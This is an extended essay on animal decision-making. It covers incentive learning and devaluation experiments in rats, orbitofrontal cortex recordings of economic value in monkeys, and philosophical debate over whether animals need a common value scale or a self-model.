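Experiments on what Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call incentive learning suggest that a rat doesn't always know what an outcome is worth to it now, although the term U(o, current state) in the formula for planning suggests that it does. In one experiment, described in the forum post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for dry pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only the sugar water relieves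 thirst, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

Other rats had pellets and sugar water in earlier sessions, with no lever or chain present. Those that had been hungry then behaved like the first group, but those that had been thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned what sugar water is worth to a thirsty rat, and could apply this to a lever they had only pressed when hungry. Heyes and Dickinson use the same finding to warn that an experimenter who tested only the first group might conclude that rats don't press levers to get something they want, when these rats just hadn't discovered that they wanted sugar water.

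Balleine found the same with hunger. To get the food, his rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap. Rats trained hungry that had never eaten the food when full kept pressing quickly when tested full, but they did not go through the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. Though Balleine hadn't set out to study this, the change in hunger immediately altered the action closest to the food, while its effect on the more distant action depended on experience.

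Dickinson has told a story about himself that follows the same pattern. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon, still acting on the value it had for him before he was sick. He began to feel nauseous only when he could see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

The value that guides a distant action therefore seems to be learned, usually when the animal eats or drinks the outcome while in the relevant state. Such an action is still far more than a habit, but a rat has to learn what it wants much as it learns what the lever does, and it can be wrong about either.

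### Rats that want salt the first time they need it

One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

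The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats had only ever found the strong solution disgusting, but they went to the lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

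After five days with free access to salt, the rats had partly gone back to avoiding the lever. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first, because the rats drank a 3% salt solution while they recovered and may have learned something from it.

A stored value can't explain the first reversal, since the only value the rats could have stored for that lever was a bad one. They must have learned that the lever was paired with salt in particular. Dayan and Berridge compare this to a decision tree with no "leaf" for pleasant saltiness, so the rat has to produce one on the spot. The mechanism could be fairly simple, though. If the lever comes to activate part of the brain's response to a salty taste, then whatever makes real salt attractive to a salt-deprived rat could make the lever attractive too.

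But the salt came whatever the rats did, and pressing the lever had no effect on it. Psychologists call the rats' behaviour a Pavlovian response, one that a signal triggers whether or not the response has any useful effect, like the pigeon's pecking at the light. The behaviour depended on the current worth of an outcome, but not on a belief that the rats could obtain it. Incentive learning concerns actions that an animal performs to get something, so the two results don't directly conflict.

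*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that rats deprived of salt for the first time work harder at responses that used to bring it. Cues for salt in the cage may excite the rats and so make them press more. Dayan and Berridge describe many experiments in which a signal for food boosts an action that the animal had learned separately.

To explain both results, the forum post proposes that innate circuits low in the brain contain the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, but respond only to outcomes the animal expects almost immediately. In the salt experiment, the squirt came at the end of an eight-second signal, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to another place and open a flap before they could drink. Balleine's finding about the flap fits this well, and so does a 1995 experiment in which incentive learning mattered more for distant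 outcomes than for near ones. The details of the circuits are speculative, but an innate rule for salt would make sense because a rat that had to learn by trial and error might die of the deficiency first.

### Which animals pass

Rats, mice and people have all passed devaluation tests. For instance, people press less for a soft drink after drinking their fill of it. Macaques pass a version in which they choose between objects that cover two different foods.

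The evidence for birds is mixed, partly because researchers have used other tests. The pigeon that kept pecking even though pecking prevented it from getting food fails the belief criterion, but only for pecking at a signal, and rats also respond to signals in this way. The starlings that chose the slower key because they had used it when hungrier were relying on a past value, but that doesn't show that they would keep pecking for a food that had since made them ill.

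Western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it, may act on what a food will be worth tomorrow as well as what it is worth now. In an experiment by Raby and others, jays learned that they would get peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble in another. When they unexpectedly had a chance to store food in the evening, they put kibble where breakfast was usually peanuts, and peanuts where it was usually kibble. Sara Shettleworth has objected that the jays might just spread each food around, avoiding places they associate with it. Seed and colleagues propose serving both foods in both places at different times of day, so that only a bird planning for breakfast would know what to put where.

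The best-known insect results don't show whether insects' actions follow the current worth of their outcome. The locusts that preferred an odour from their hungry sessions probably smelled it more strongly, and no one changed the worth of the grass after those sessions. A bee flying home by a new route uses a stored map to reach something it wants, but the navigation experiments don't spoil the goal and then test whether the bee still sets out. There is no obvious practical obstacle to such a test. An insect could learn to turn left in a maze for one food and right for another, eat its fill of one of them elsewhere, and then choose between the two arms when both are empty.

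### What a rat that passes has inside it

The worm's preference for one bacterium did not show whether the worm had an inner state for the food's value that an experimenter could change separately. A devaluation experiment makes such a change by altering a food's value in one place, and the effect appears in an action somewhere else. Whatever produces this effect stands for the food, is separate from the link between lever and movement, and helps control the pressing. It therefore meets the conditions for an explicit representation, although only examining the brain could show what form it takes.

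The representation need not be a belief or a desire in the form of a sentence. Dickinson has also proposed an associative account, in which the idea of pressing calls up the idea of the pellet, and the pellet's current value then makes the rat more or less likely to press. A rat that worked this way would pass the test without drawing any inference, but it would still have to represent the pellet and what the pellet is worth.

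Like the device that stores a number for each food, a rat can do all this without representing itself. Thirst affects the calculation by changing the values, and the rat does not need to represent that it is thirsty.

Passing the test shows that the worth of one or two foods to the rat can rise and fall and that certain actions follow, but not that the rat could rank every pair of things it might pursue or that its rankings would be transitive. If disgust at the thought of a pellet suppresses pressing, the rat doesn't even have to compare the pellet with anything else. My numbers for pellets and sugar water put both on one scale, but a rat could pass a one-lever test without any such scale.

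## Whether brains compute a common value, and what it would be for

A monkey might trade one drop of grape juice for four drops of apple juice, but not for two. Such a monkey is a better candidate than the rat for having a single scale of worth. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, think the monkey's brain assigns each offer a common value, a single quantity that lets it compare unlike options, and then picks the offer with the higher value.

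Hayden and Niv think that brains may be able to compute a common value but usually don't. Such a value would be a number for each item or outcome, on a single scale that covers food, water and leisure. It would have to measure how much each option is worth, not just rank the options. Economists need only assume that people choose as if they had such a number, but neuroeconomists have generally gone further and looked for it in the brain.

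### What a drop of juice is worth

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. The researchers inferred from each monkey's choices how much of one juice it would trade for the other. Later experiments from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory estimate this with a formula that, in its simplest form, is

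P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A)),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer. Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 84%. The monkey is indifferent when the amount of B is exp(−a₀/a₁) times the amount of A. If a₀ is −3.3 and a₁ is 3, this ratio is 3, so one drop of A is worth three drops of B. The monkey would then choose two drops of B over one of A about 11% of the time, and four drops of B about 80% of the time. A larger a₁ would make the switch sharper.

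*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of neuron found in monkeys choosing between two juices. An offer value cell's firing varies with the value of one of the juices on offer. A chosen value cell's firing varies with the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and a chosen juice cell's firing indicates only which juice the monkey takes. The table shows what each would track if one drop of A were worth three of B, with all values in drops of B.

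| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | A |

In the last two rows, the monkey gets six drops of one juice or two drops of another, and a chosen value cell responds to both in the same way. Such a cell seems to measure how much the juice is worth to the monkey, regardless of which juice it is. These three variables explained the neurons' activity significantly better than many others the researchers tried, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. The neurons' activity did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on, or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose it.

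Other laboratories have found similar signals when monkeys trade juice against delay or physical effort. Male macaques will give up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and Watson and Platt found that orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value of the pictures, as measured by that trade. Brain scans of people show value signals for money, food, electric shocks and imaginary rescues. But the human signals tend to be nearer the midline of the brain than the monkey signals, in a region with few connections to the one where monkeys have them. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai admit that this is puzzling. In rats, separate groups of cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, though one would expect a common value signal to combine the two.

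Padoa-Schioppa and Cai nevertheless propose that the area's primary function is to compute what goods are and what they are worth. In WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, Padoa-Schioppa suggests that the same circuit probably handles decisions about which career to follow and whom to marry. The juice experiments can't support such broad claims, but they do show that the activity of some neurons in a monkey's brain varies with a quantity that economists had only inferred from choices.

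### Firing rates that depend on the alternatives

A reward's common value should stay the same whatever else is on offer, but it seemed to change in early recordings by Tremblay and Schultz. Neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this to mean that the neurons encode which reward the animal prefers. The brain would have to compare the two rewards before producing that signal, so the signal couldn't be an input to the comparison.

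Padoa-Schioppa and Cai have a different explanation. Neurons can only fire so fast, but values vary enormously, so the neurons adapt to the current range of values. Suppose a cell fires at up to 20 spikes a second. If its juice comes in offers worth up to 10 units, an offer worth 4 produces 8 spikes a second. If the best offer is worth 4, the same offer produces 20. An observer who tested only that offer in each setting would mistake the change in scale for a change in how much the juice was valued. The firing range of offer value cells also didn't depend on whether the juice was the preferred one, which it should have if the cells were encoding preference.

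Within a fixed range, these cells' responses can also be independent of the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) report in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* that cells encoding the value of one juice did so in the same way whichever juice was offered with it. An animal that chose by comparing such values could not choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Adaptation explains the early recordings well, but it doesn't address all of Hayden and Niv's concerns. When monkeys see two offers one after the other, neurons in several value-related areas respond to the second offer according to how much better or worse it is than the first, which looks like a comparison already under way. Even the response to the first offer helps predict whether the monkey will choose it.

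Adaptation also suggests that the offer value cells, which feed the choice, don't share a common scale, because the cells for each juice adapt to that juice's own range. If apple juice is worth up to 10 units and grape juice up to 5, then 20 spikes a second means 10 units in the apple cells and 5 in the grape cells. A circuit that compared the raw firing rates would get many choices wrong. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the ranges doesn't shift monkeys' preferences, so something later in the circuit must put the two signals on the same scale. The chosen value cells do adapt to a single range for both juices, but they encode the value of what the monkey has chosen, not the values of the offers being compared.

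Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that a neuron encoding the value of one good became associated with a different good when the context changed. The device with one stored number per food is therefore a poor model of this part of the brain. The monkey may work out values when it needs them, using cells that it will later use for something else.

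### Changing choices with an electric current

All of this evidence is correlational, and neurons could track value without influencing choice, perhaps because the brain uses them for learning or attention. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues therefore stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of three rhesus monkeys during choices. The cells for different juices are mixed together and an electrode excites all the cells near it, so they couldn't simply make apple juice seem better.

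In the first experiment by Ballesta and colleagues, two monkeys saw one offer for half a second and then, after a gap, the other. On about half the trials, the researchers passed a strong current of at least 100 microamps while one offer was on the screen. Across 29 sessions, stimulation during the first offer biased the monkeys towards the second. Across 25 other sessions, stimulation during the second offer biased them towards the first and made their choices more erratic. The researchers conclude that the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen, and that during the second offer it disrupted the comparison too. But a monkey that had failed to take in one offer might also favour the other.

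The second experiment is harder to explain away, because it used adaptation to make the same current affect two juices differently. In the earlier example, the apple cells cover 10 units of value with 20 spikes a second, and the grape cells cover 5 units with the same 20 spikes. Each extra spike a second therefore corresponds to half a unit of value in the apple cells and a quarter of a unit in the grape cells. A weak current that adds 2 spikes a second to both groups should raise the value of apple juice by 1 unit and that of grape juice by half a unit, which should push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range of values.

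Over 97 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, the monkeys' choices tended to shift in this way. Both offers were on the screen together, so the current could not have blocked out just one of them. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the juices and electrode position the same and changed only the ranges, and the bias usually changed as they had predicted. The monkeys also responded faster when stimulated, as they do when the juice they choose is worth more.

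Monkeys chose the juice with the wider range more often even without the current, so a monkey confused by the current might have fallen back on its usual choice. But the effect was still there when the researchers checked 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. Across all sessions, the correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in choice was only about 0.34, which accounts for some 12% of the variation, though a much stronger correlation would be surprising with an electrode that excites a random handful of cells.

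Some findings from the same laboratory complicate the idea that these cells determine which offer a monkey chooses. If they do, a chance rise in the firing of the apple cells ought to make the monkey more likely to choose apple when it finds two offers almost equally good. In *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (2013), Padoa-Schioppa found, to his surprise, that such close decisions did not reflect fluctuations in the offer value cells. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison of offers without altering their values, so the area probably does more than supply values to a comparison made elsewhere.

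The range experiment is still the best evidence that monkeys use something like a value to choose. Attention or general arousal would not normally favour whichever juice had the wider range. But the experiment may not distinguish a value from a graded tendency to choose each juice, because the current would have the same effect on a tendency that the brain scaled in the same way.

### The trouble with measuring value

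A monkey pays more attention to a picture that promises a lot of juice, responds to it more vigorously and is more surprised if the juice doesn't arrive. Hayden and Niv argue that a neuron can therefore look as if it encodes value when it encodes something else that rises with value, such as attention. They also point out that some orbitofrontal neurons become more active as value rises and others less active, while the majority show no relation to value.

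This is roughly what one would see if the neurons encoded the identity of each option. If each neuron's responses to three options fell in an arbitrary order, a third of the neurons would still match the order of value, either rising or falling, because two of the six possible orders do. Such coincidences are rarer in experiments with more amounts and more kinds of juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review of ideas about this area, also describes neurons whose response to an odour declined once the animal had drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. Identity coding can't easily explain this decline, because the odour still identified the same juice. The animal's desire for the juice had fallen, though its attention to the odour may have fallen as well.

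Hayden and Niv's deeper objection is that nobody can measure value apart from choice. Different ways of asking people what something is worth to them give different answers, so it is unclear which answer a neuron's activity should match. People also come to prefer a snack after an experimenter merely directs more attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes with the preference. If the snack's economic worth hasn't changed, the neurons seem to follow preference. If we say instead that attention raised its worth, then any choice can count as maximising value, and the claim that people maximise value explains nothing. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no independent reference point for checking a value.

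Padoa-Schioppa's side answers that neurons can supply the reference point. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that the discovery of distinct groups of cells for offers and choices provides a long-sought validation of the construct of value. The monkeys in the study showed biases when they saw the juices in sequence, and the researchers traced different biases to different stages of the decision. If offer value cells encode the values of the two juices correctly and a bias appears only later, it makes sense to say that the monkey chose against its own valuation, which its choices alone could never show.

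This seems to be the right kind of answer, although it relies on first identifying the offer value cells, which depends on choices. Some circularity of this sort is normal in science. Nobody can measure temperature apart from its effects either, but mercury and alcohol thermometers agree well enough that it is reasonable to believe in a common cause. Value would be in a similar position if choices, response times, willingness to work and neuronal activity all agreed. The discrepancies that Hayden and Niv cite show that in people they often don't. That is a serious problem for a single value scale, though further measurements could make it better or worse.

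### Two small offers and one large one

Hayden and Niv suggest a test that would make value much harder to confuse with the variables that usually accompany it. A monkey learns that one picture means 0.1 millilitres of juice, a second also means 0.1, and a third means 0.2. It then sees the first two together for the first time, as a joint offer. Neurons that encode value should respond to the pair as they do to the third picture, because the monkey would get 0.2 millilitres either way. Neurons that encode the identity of pictures would not be expected to respond alike. A monkey that had learned only how strongly to go for each picture would have no trained tendency towards the pair.

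Hayden and Niv started from an experiment in which Rich and Wallis recorded many orbitofrontal neurons at once while monkeys looked at pictures worth 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer could tell from the neurons' activity which of the four amounts a picture stood for, but it could have done this just as well if the brain had treated the amounts as four unrelated things. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had combined offers in the way they suggested.

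They call the property they are looking for "additivity", which can mislead, because two small offers together don't need to produce twice the firing of one. Suppose a monkey values juice at the square root of its volume in millilitres. It then values 0.1 millilitres at 0.32 and 0.2 millilitres at 0.45, which is less than twice 0.32. Two offers of 0.1 millilitres should still produce the same firing together as a single offer of 0.2, because the brain would have to add the amounts before valuing them. If we tested whether the responses to the separate offers add up, we would wrongly conclude that this monkey has no common value.

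The standard juice task already includes something close to Hayden and Niv's test. The monkeys see each offer as a cluster of coloured squares, one for each unit of juice, and the firing of offer value cells rises almost linearly with the number of squares. However, these monkeys have had a great deal of practice with clusters of every size, and Hayden and Niv's test is strong because the combination is new.

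Even neurons that passed this test might be encoding total volume rather than value, because with a single kind of juice they would respond in the same way to the joint offer and the large one. Offers that mix different rewards can rule this out. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, on Wolfram Schultz's website, describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles that the monkeys liked equally, although the amounts of juice differed, and more strongly to a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one juice. So these neurons were not measuring volume. But the monkeys had to choose between bundles many times before the experimenters could tell which they liked equally, so the neurons may have been following preferences that the monkeys had already formed for those bundles. An experiment that combined the two ideas, by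 offering a mixture of different juices that the monkey had never seen together, would be more telling than either.

### Rats that choose without the orbitofrontal cortex

If the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the values for economic choices, an animal should choose badly without it. Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and others adapted the juice task for rats, using food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets on offer. The rats traded the flavours off much as monkeys do, at rates from one for one to more than eight for one, and their preferences were transitive.

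Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, used light to silence the outer part of the area while rats made these choices. This didn't change what the rats chose, although the same silencing did stop them from adjusting their responses to signals for a food that had been devalued. The obvious objection was that the researchers had silenced the wrong part. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), they silenced the inner part in six rats. On average, the rats were indifferent between one pellet of the preferred flavour and about 1.65 of the other, whether the laser was on or off. Silencing didn't make their choices more variable either.

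In comments that *eLife* published, the reviewers questioned whether the silencing had worked. One thought that testing had begun two or three weeks after surgery, before the neurons could have made enough of the light-sensitive protein. The journal first rejected the paper largely for this reason, then reconsidered after learning that testing had begun after seven or eight weeks. The researchers had also shown that silencing reduced how long rats kept working when each reward took more effort than the last, but a reviewer found this effect rather small, at about two trials. Another reviewer asked how big an effect on choice the experiment could have missed. Gardner and colleagues added confidence intervals, which extend about 11% either side of the average exchange rate, so the experiment rules out a collapse of the rats' preferences but not a slight shift.

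A more interesting doubt was that a rat that had chosen between two flavours many times, such as bacon and banana, might no longer need to evaluate them. Gardner and colleagues again found no effect in about the first 30% of each session, when a pair of flavours was least familiar, but they conceded that this wasn't a fair test because the rats had already trained on every pair.

Their later experiments suggest that the reviewer had a point. In *Real-time value integration during economic choice is regulated by orbitofrontal cortex* (2019), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues changed the value of a food before the choice task, and this time silencing the area disrupted the rats' behaviour. In a further study, Gardner and others found that rats needed the outer part of the area when first working out a set of choices or revising it, but not for choices they had already established.

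Mice seem to need the orbitofrontal cortex even for established choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing its outer part erratically changed the rate at which mice traded one juice for another and made their choices more variable. Padoa-Schioppa worked on the mouse study and Schoenbaum's group did the rat studies, so each laboratory has found what its own theory predicts. Differences in species, food and training could also explain the disagreement. A reviewer had asked Gardner's group whether any manipulation could shift an animal's exchange rate, and the mouse experiment shows that one can.

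In monkeys, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex produces a pattern closer to the one in rats. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central part of this area keep their basic food preferences but fail to adjust their choices after eating their fill of one food. In people, Camille and others found that patients with damage to the area made circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) significantly more often than healthy people. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as a sign that the patients could no longer compute or compare values at all. Poor memory for their earlier choices might also have made the patients choose this way.

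This evidence suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex is useful when something has changed, and that ordinary preferences can survive without it. It doesn't show that an intact rat chooses familiar pellets without any common value, because another part of its brain could hold one.

### How to compare flats without a common scale

Hayden and Niv argue that people can choose by comparing options one feature at a time, even when the options differ in so many ways that a common scale seems necessary. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents, then sizes, then neighbourhoods, without giving each flat a single score. People also seem to prefer this method, according to Hayden and Niv. When participants in experiments can choose which information to uncover, they tend to look at one feature across all the options before moving on to the next.

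A simple rule of this kind is to take the cheaper flat if the rents differ by more than $100, and otherwise the larger one. This rule never puts money and space on one scale, but it can make a shopper's choices circular. Suppose flat A has 50 square metres for $1,000, B has 60 for $1,080, and C has 70 for $1,160. The rule picks B over A and C over B, because the rents in each pair differ by only $80 and the flat it picks is larger. But it picks A over C, because C costs $160 more.

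People do sometimes choose in circles, which Hayden and Niv count in favour of such rules. They also mention shoppers who spend a long time choosing between brands of tuna to save money worth much less than that time. If brains routinely converted everything into one currency, comparing time with money should be easy. The example is a good one, but in other cases people compare time with money well enough to choose jobs and train tickets. And a rule that works for choosing flats might not work for an animal choosing between drinking, eating and running away.

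### Whether drives are enough

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that simple drives can control behaviour without desire-like states. The outside world is full of misleading signals, because predators hide and prey animals disguise themselves, so an animal can benefit from building a picture of its surroundings from many cues. But no organ benefits from concealing a water shortage from the brain. If the body's internal signals are reliable, thirst can trigger drinking and hunger can trigger eating, and the animal needs only a way to settle which drive goes first.

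The philosopher David Spurrett replied in *The Descent of Preferences* (2021) that internal signals are ambiguous. Tiredness, for instance, can come from hunger, illness or lack of sleep, and the remedies differ. The thirsty rats support him, since they didn't press for sugar water until they had drunk it while thirsty. Their bodies were surely signalling a shortage of water, but the rats couldn't tell from that signal which lever would help. The rats that sought salt the first time they lacked it support Sterelny, since an inborn link was enough for that need. In any case, ambiguity shows only that an animal may need to interpret its internal signals. It could interpret them perfectly and still act on one drive at a time, without comparing its drives on a common scale.

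Spurrett's other argument comes closer to supporting a common value. Actions rarely satisfy one need without setting back others. Suppose a unit of water is currently worth 1.2 to an animal and a unit of food is worth 1. A spring offers 3 units of water, and a fruit tree offers 2 units of water and 4 of food. An animal that always obeyed its strongest drive would go to the spring, which is worth 3.6, and miss the tree, which is worth 6.4. Suppose also that a fox sometimes waits near the tree, and that an injury has a value of −40. If the chance of injury is 2%, the tree is still worth 5.6 and the animal should go there. If the chance is 10%, the tree is worth only 2.4 and the spring is better. A fixed rule of ignoring the fox or avoiding it would therefore be wrong in one of these cases. Spurrett argues that an animal with many possible actions, each with several kinds of harm and benefit,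 does better if it represents their expected values.

The argument shows that needs have to influence one another by degrees, but it is less clear that this requires a represented value. Thirst, hunger and fear could each add to or subtract from the animal's tendency to approach the tree, and the animal could act on whichever tendency is strongest. The sum would work like a common currency just before the animal acts. *E. coli* does something similar when an attractant and a repellent together affect its tumbling, and we can explain this without assuming it has expectations about either.

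The bacterium can't use the sum for an action it isn't about to perform. An animal that can estimate what the tree is worth before setting out can compare it with a spring on the other side of a hill, and can change its plans when it learns that the fox has died. It can also combine a benefit it has just learned about with a drawback it has known for years. Spurrett's case is strongest for animals that face such problems, and it fits the finding that rats need their orbitofrontal cortex mainly when they have to take new information into account.

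Spurrett concedes that no organism does this completely or consistently. His argument can still hold, because a demanding ability can be worth having even if an animal uses it only part of the time, just as few animals run at full speed everywhere. But if animals make some choices by representing expected values and others by drives, habits or rules of thumb, we can't infer from the usefulness of a common value that an animal used one in any particular choice. The concession also brings Spurrett close to Hayden and Niv, who accept that brains may calculate values when two options are hard to tell apart and the difference matters. They disagree mostly about how often brains do this.

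### The cost of storing reactions

In *Efficient Cognition* (2018), Armin Schulz argues that representing preferences can save an animal nervous tissue. An animal that relies on separate reactions has to store a great many of them, and building and maintaining the tissue to do so takes a lot of energy. His argument depends less on the quality of any single decision than on this saving.

Storing one number per food takes far less room than a table of pairs, and the saving grows when an animal's needs vary. An animal with five levels of hunger, five of thirst and four of danger can be in 100 possible conditions. Suppose it knows six places to go, but only some are within reach at any time. There are 57 possible menus of two or more places, so storing a separate reaction for every menu in every condition would take 5,700 entries. If the animal instead stores how much food, water and safety each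 place offers, and how much each of these matters at each level of need, it needs 18 numbers for the places and 14 for the needs, or 32 in total.

However, hardly any animal that lacks values would store its reactions so wastefully. "Go to water if thirst exceeds hunger" covers every combination of the two needs with one rule. A network of neurons that has learned what to do in some conditions can also respond sensibly in similar ones, without a separate connection for each. The realistic alternative to a common value is a compact set of tendencies and rules, which may take up even less room than the 32 numbers but leads to some bad choices. Calculating a value also takes time and energy for each decision, which a ready-made reaction avoids. An animal that stops to evaluate six hiding places may be caught before it chooses one.

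Schulz's argument therefore works best for an animal with many needs, changing options and enough time to choose between them. A worm that only has to bend its head towards the better of two foods has little to gain from the extra machinery. The argument also requires that a place's value can be built up from a few features. If water were worth having only at places with shade, and food only at places without it, the animal would have to store more combinations and lose part of the benefit.

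## Choosing without a model of oneself

An animal that stores how much food matters at each level of hunger can use those values only if something in it registers how hungry it is. This may not require the animal to represent itself as the one that is hungry. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, an article on the biology of pain, hold that an animal needs a self-model whenever it evaluates its options by their future consequences. If they are right, a rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets has a self-model. But people use "self-model" for several different abilities, and most choices need only the simplest of them.

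### Four things that get called a self-model

A signal of bodily state, such as hunger, lets an animal's choices follow its needs. Food becomes worth more relative to water or rest when hunger is strong, and less when it is weak.

Many animals also predict the sensory effects of their own movements. A cricket's song is loud enough to overwhelm its own hearing, and James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig showed in 2006 that a neuron driven by the cricket's singing circuit dampens its hearing in time with each chirp. Such predictions help an animal distinguish sensations it caused from those with other causes. If a fly predicts that its turn will shift the scene 20 degrees across its eyes and the scene shifts 25, something else caused the other 5. The prediction gives the fly better information for choosing but doesn't rank its options.

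A representation of its own knowledge or uncertainty lets an animal look again before choosing, skip a risky choice or settle for a smaller but certain reward.

A self-model in the strict sense represents the animal as one thing among others. Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik tested part of this ability in 2017 by asking elephants to hand over a stick tied to the mat they were standing on. The elephants usually stepped off the mat first, and rarely did so when the stick was loose. They seem to have treated their own bodies as obstacles. Such a model helps with choices where the animal itself is part of the problem.

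### Whose hunger it is

The philosopher John Perry explained in "Thought without Representation" (1986) how a thought can depend on something that it doesn't represent. He imagined a small community in Z-land whose people never travel or talk to anyone elsewhere. When a Z-lander sees rain and says "It is raining", the others fetch their umbrellas. The remark's truth depends on the weather in Z-land, but no word in it stands for Z-land. Perry argued that nothing in the speaker's thought has to either, because the rain Z-landers see and the rain they prepare for are always in the same place. In his terms, the thought *concerns* Z-land without being *about* it.

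A hunger signal works in the same way. It comes from one animal's body and affects only that animal's behaviour, so it can't be mistaken for another animal's hunger. The signal therefore needs to indicate how strong the hunger is, but not whose it is.

If the Z-landers started telephoning relatives elsewhere, they would need to represent their location, because "It is raining" could be true at one end of the line and false at the other. An animal is in a similar position when it has to deal with another's hunger. *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays* (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that these birds adjust the food they share to the other bird's needs. A jay that does this has to keep two needs apart, but it could register its own hunger from inside and work out its partner's from what she has eaten, without putting the two in the same terms. It would have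 to represent itself as one of two hungry birds only if it did something like compare their hunger.

### What a hungry locust learns

The effect of a bodily signal can outlast the signal, as it did in the locust experiment that Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer published in 2006. According to the University of Oxford's account, *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), locusts favoured peppermint-flavoured grass over lemon if they had been hungrier when they met the peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed, so the locusts didn't simply like peppermint.

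Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report that in starlings, pigeons and fish, the animals' state during learning affected their preference, but their state when choosing did not. Effort had a similar effect to hunger. Starlings that had needed more flights to earn one reward than another later preferred the signal for the reward that had taken more flights, even though neither now required flying.

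A small change to the learning rules described earlier is enough to produce this pattern:

V ← V + α(m × r − V)

V is the stored value of a flavour, r is the amount of food, α is the speed of learning, and m is the animal's need at that moment. Suppose r is 1 for every blade of grass, and m is 3 when a locust is hungry and 1 when it is nearly full. If the locust learns about peppermint when hungry and lemon when nearly full, V will approach 3 for peppermint and 1 for lemon, and the locust will then choose peppermint however hungry it is. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that a model whose prediction error depends on the animal's state reproduces such preferences.

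The animal's own condition shapes its preference, but nothing in the rule represents the animal. After learning, V contains no information about hunger's part in setting it. If a locust could represent that the peppermint grass had seemed good *because it was hungry at the time*, it could correct for this. The missing correction shows that the preference can arise without a self-model, but it doesn't prove that locusts lack one, since people, who certainly have one, also overvalue things they gave up a lot to get. If the locusts merely smell the peppermint more strongly, as the work on their odour receptors suggests, they need even less than the formula requires.

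### Bees that decline to choose

Some insects seem to respond to their own ignorance. In Perry and Barron's *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013), free-flying bees entered a chamber with two targets and a black bar. The target above the bar held sugar solution, and the one below it held a bitter liquid. The researchers made some trials harder by moving the targets closer to the bar. On some trials, a bee could leave for the next chamber without choosing.

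The bees left more often when the trial was hard, and they chose correctly more often when they were free to leave than when they had to choose. They also used the exit in a new task. Perry and Barron considered the bees' performance comparable to that of primates in a similar test.

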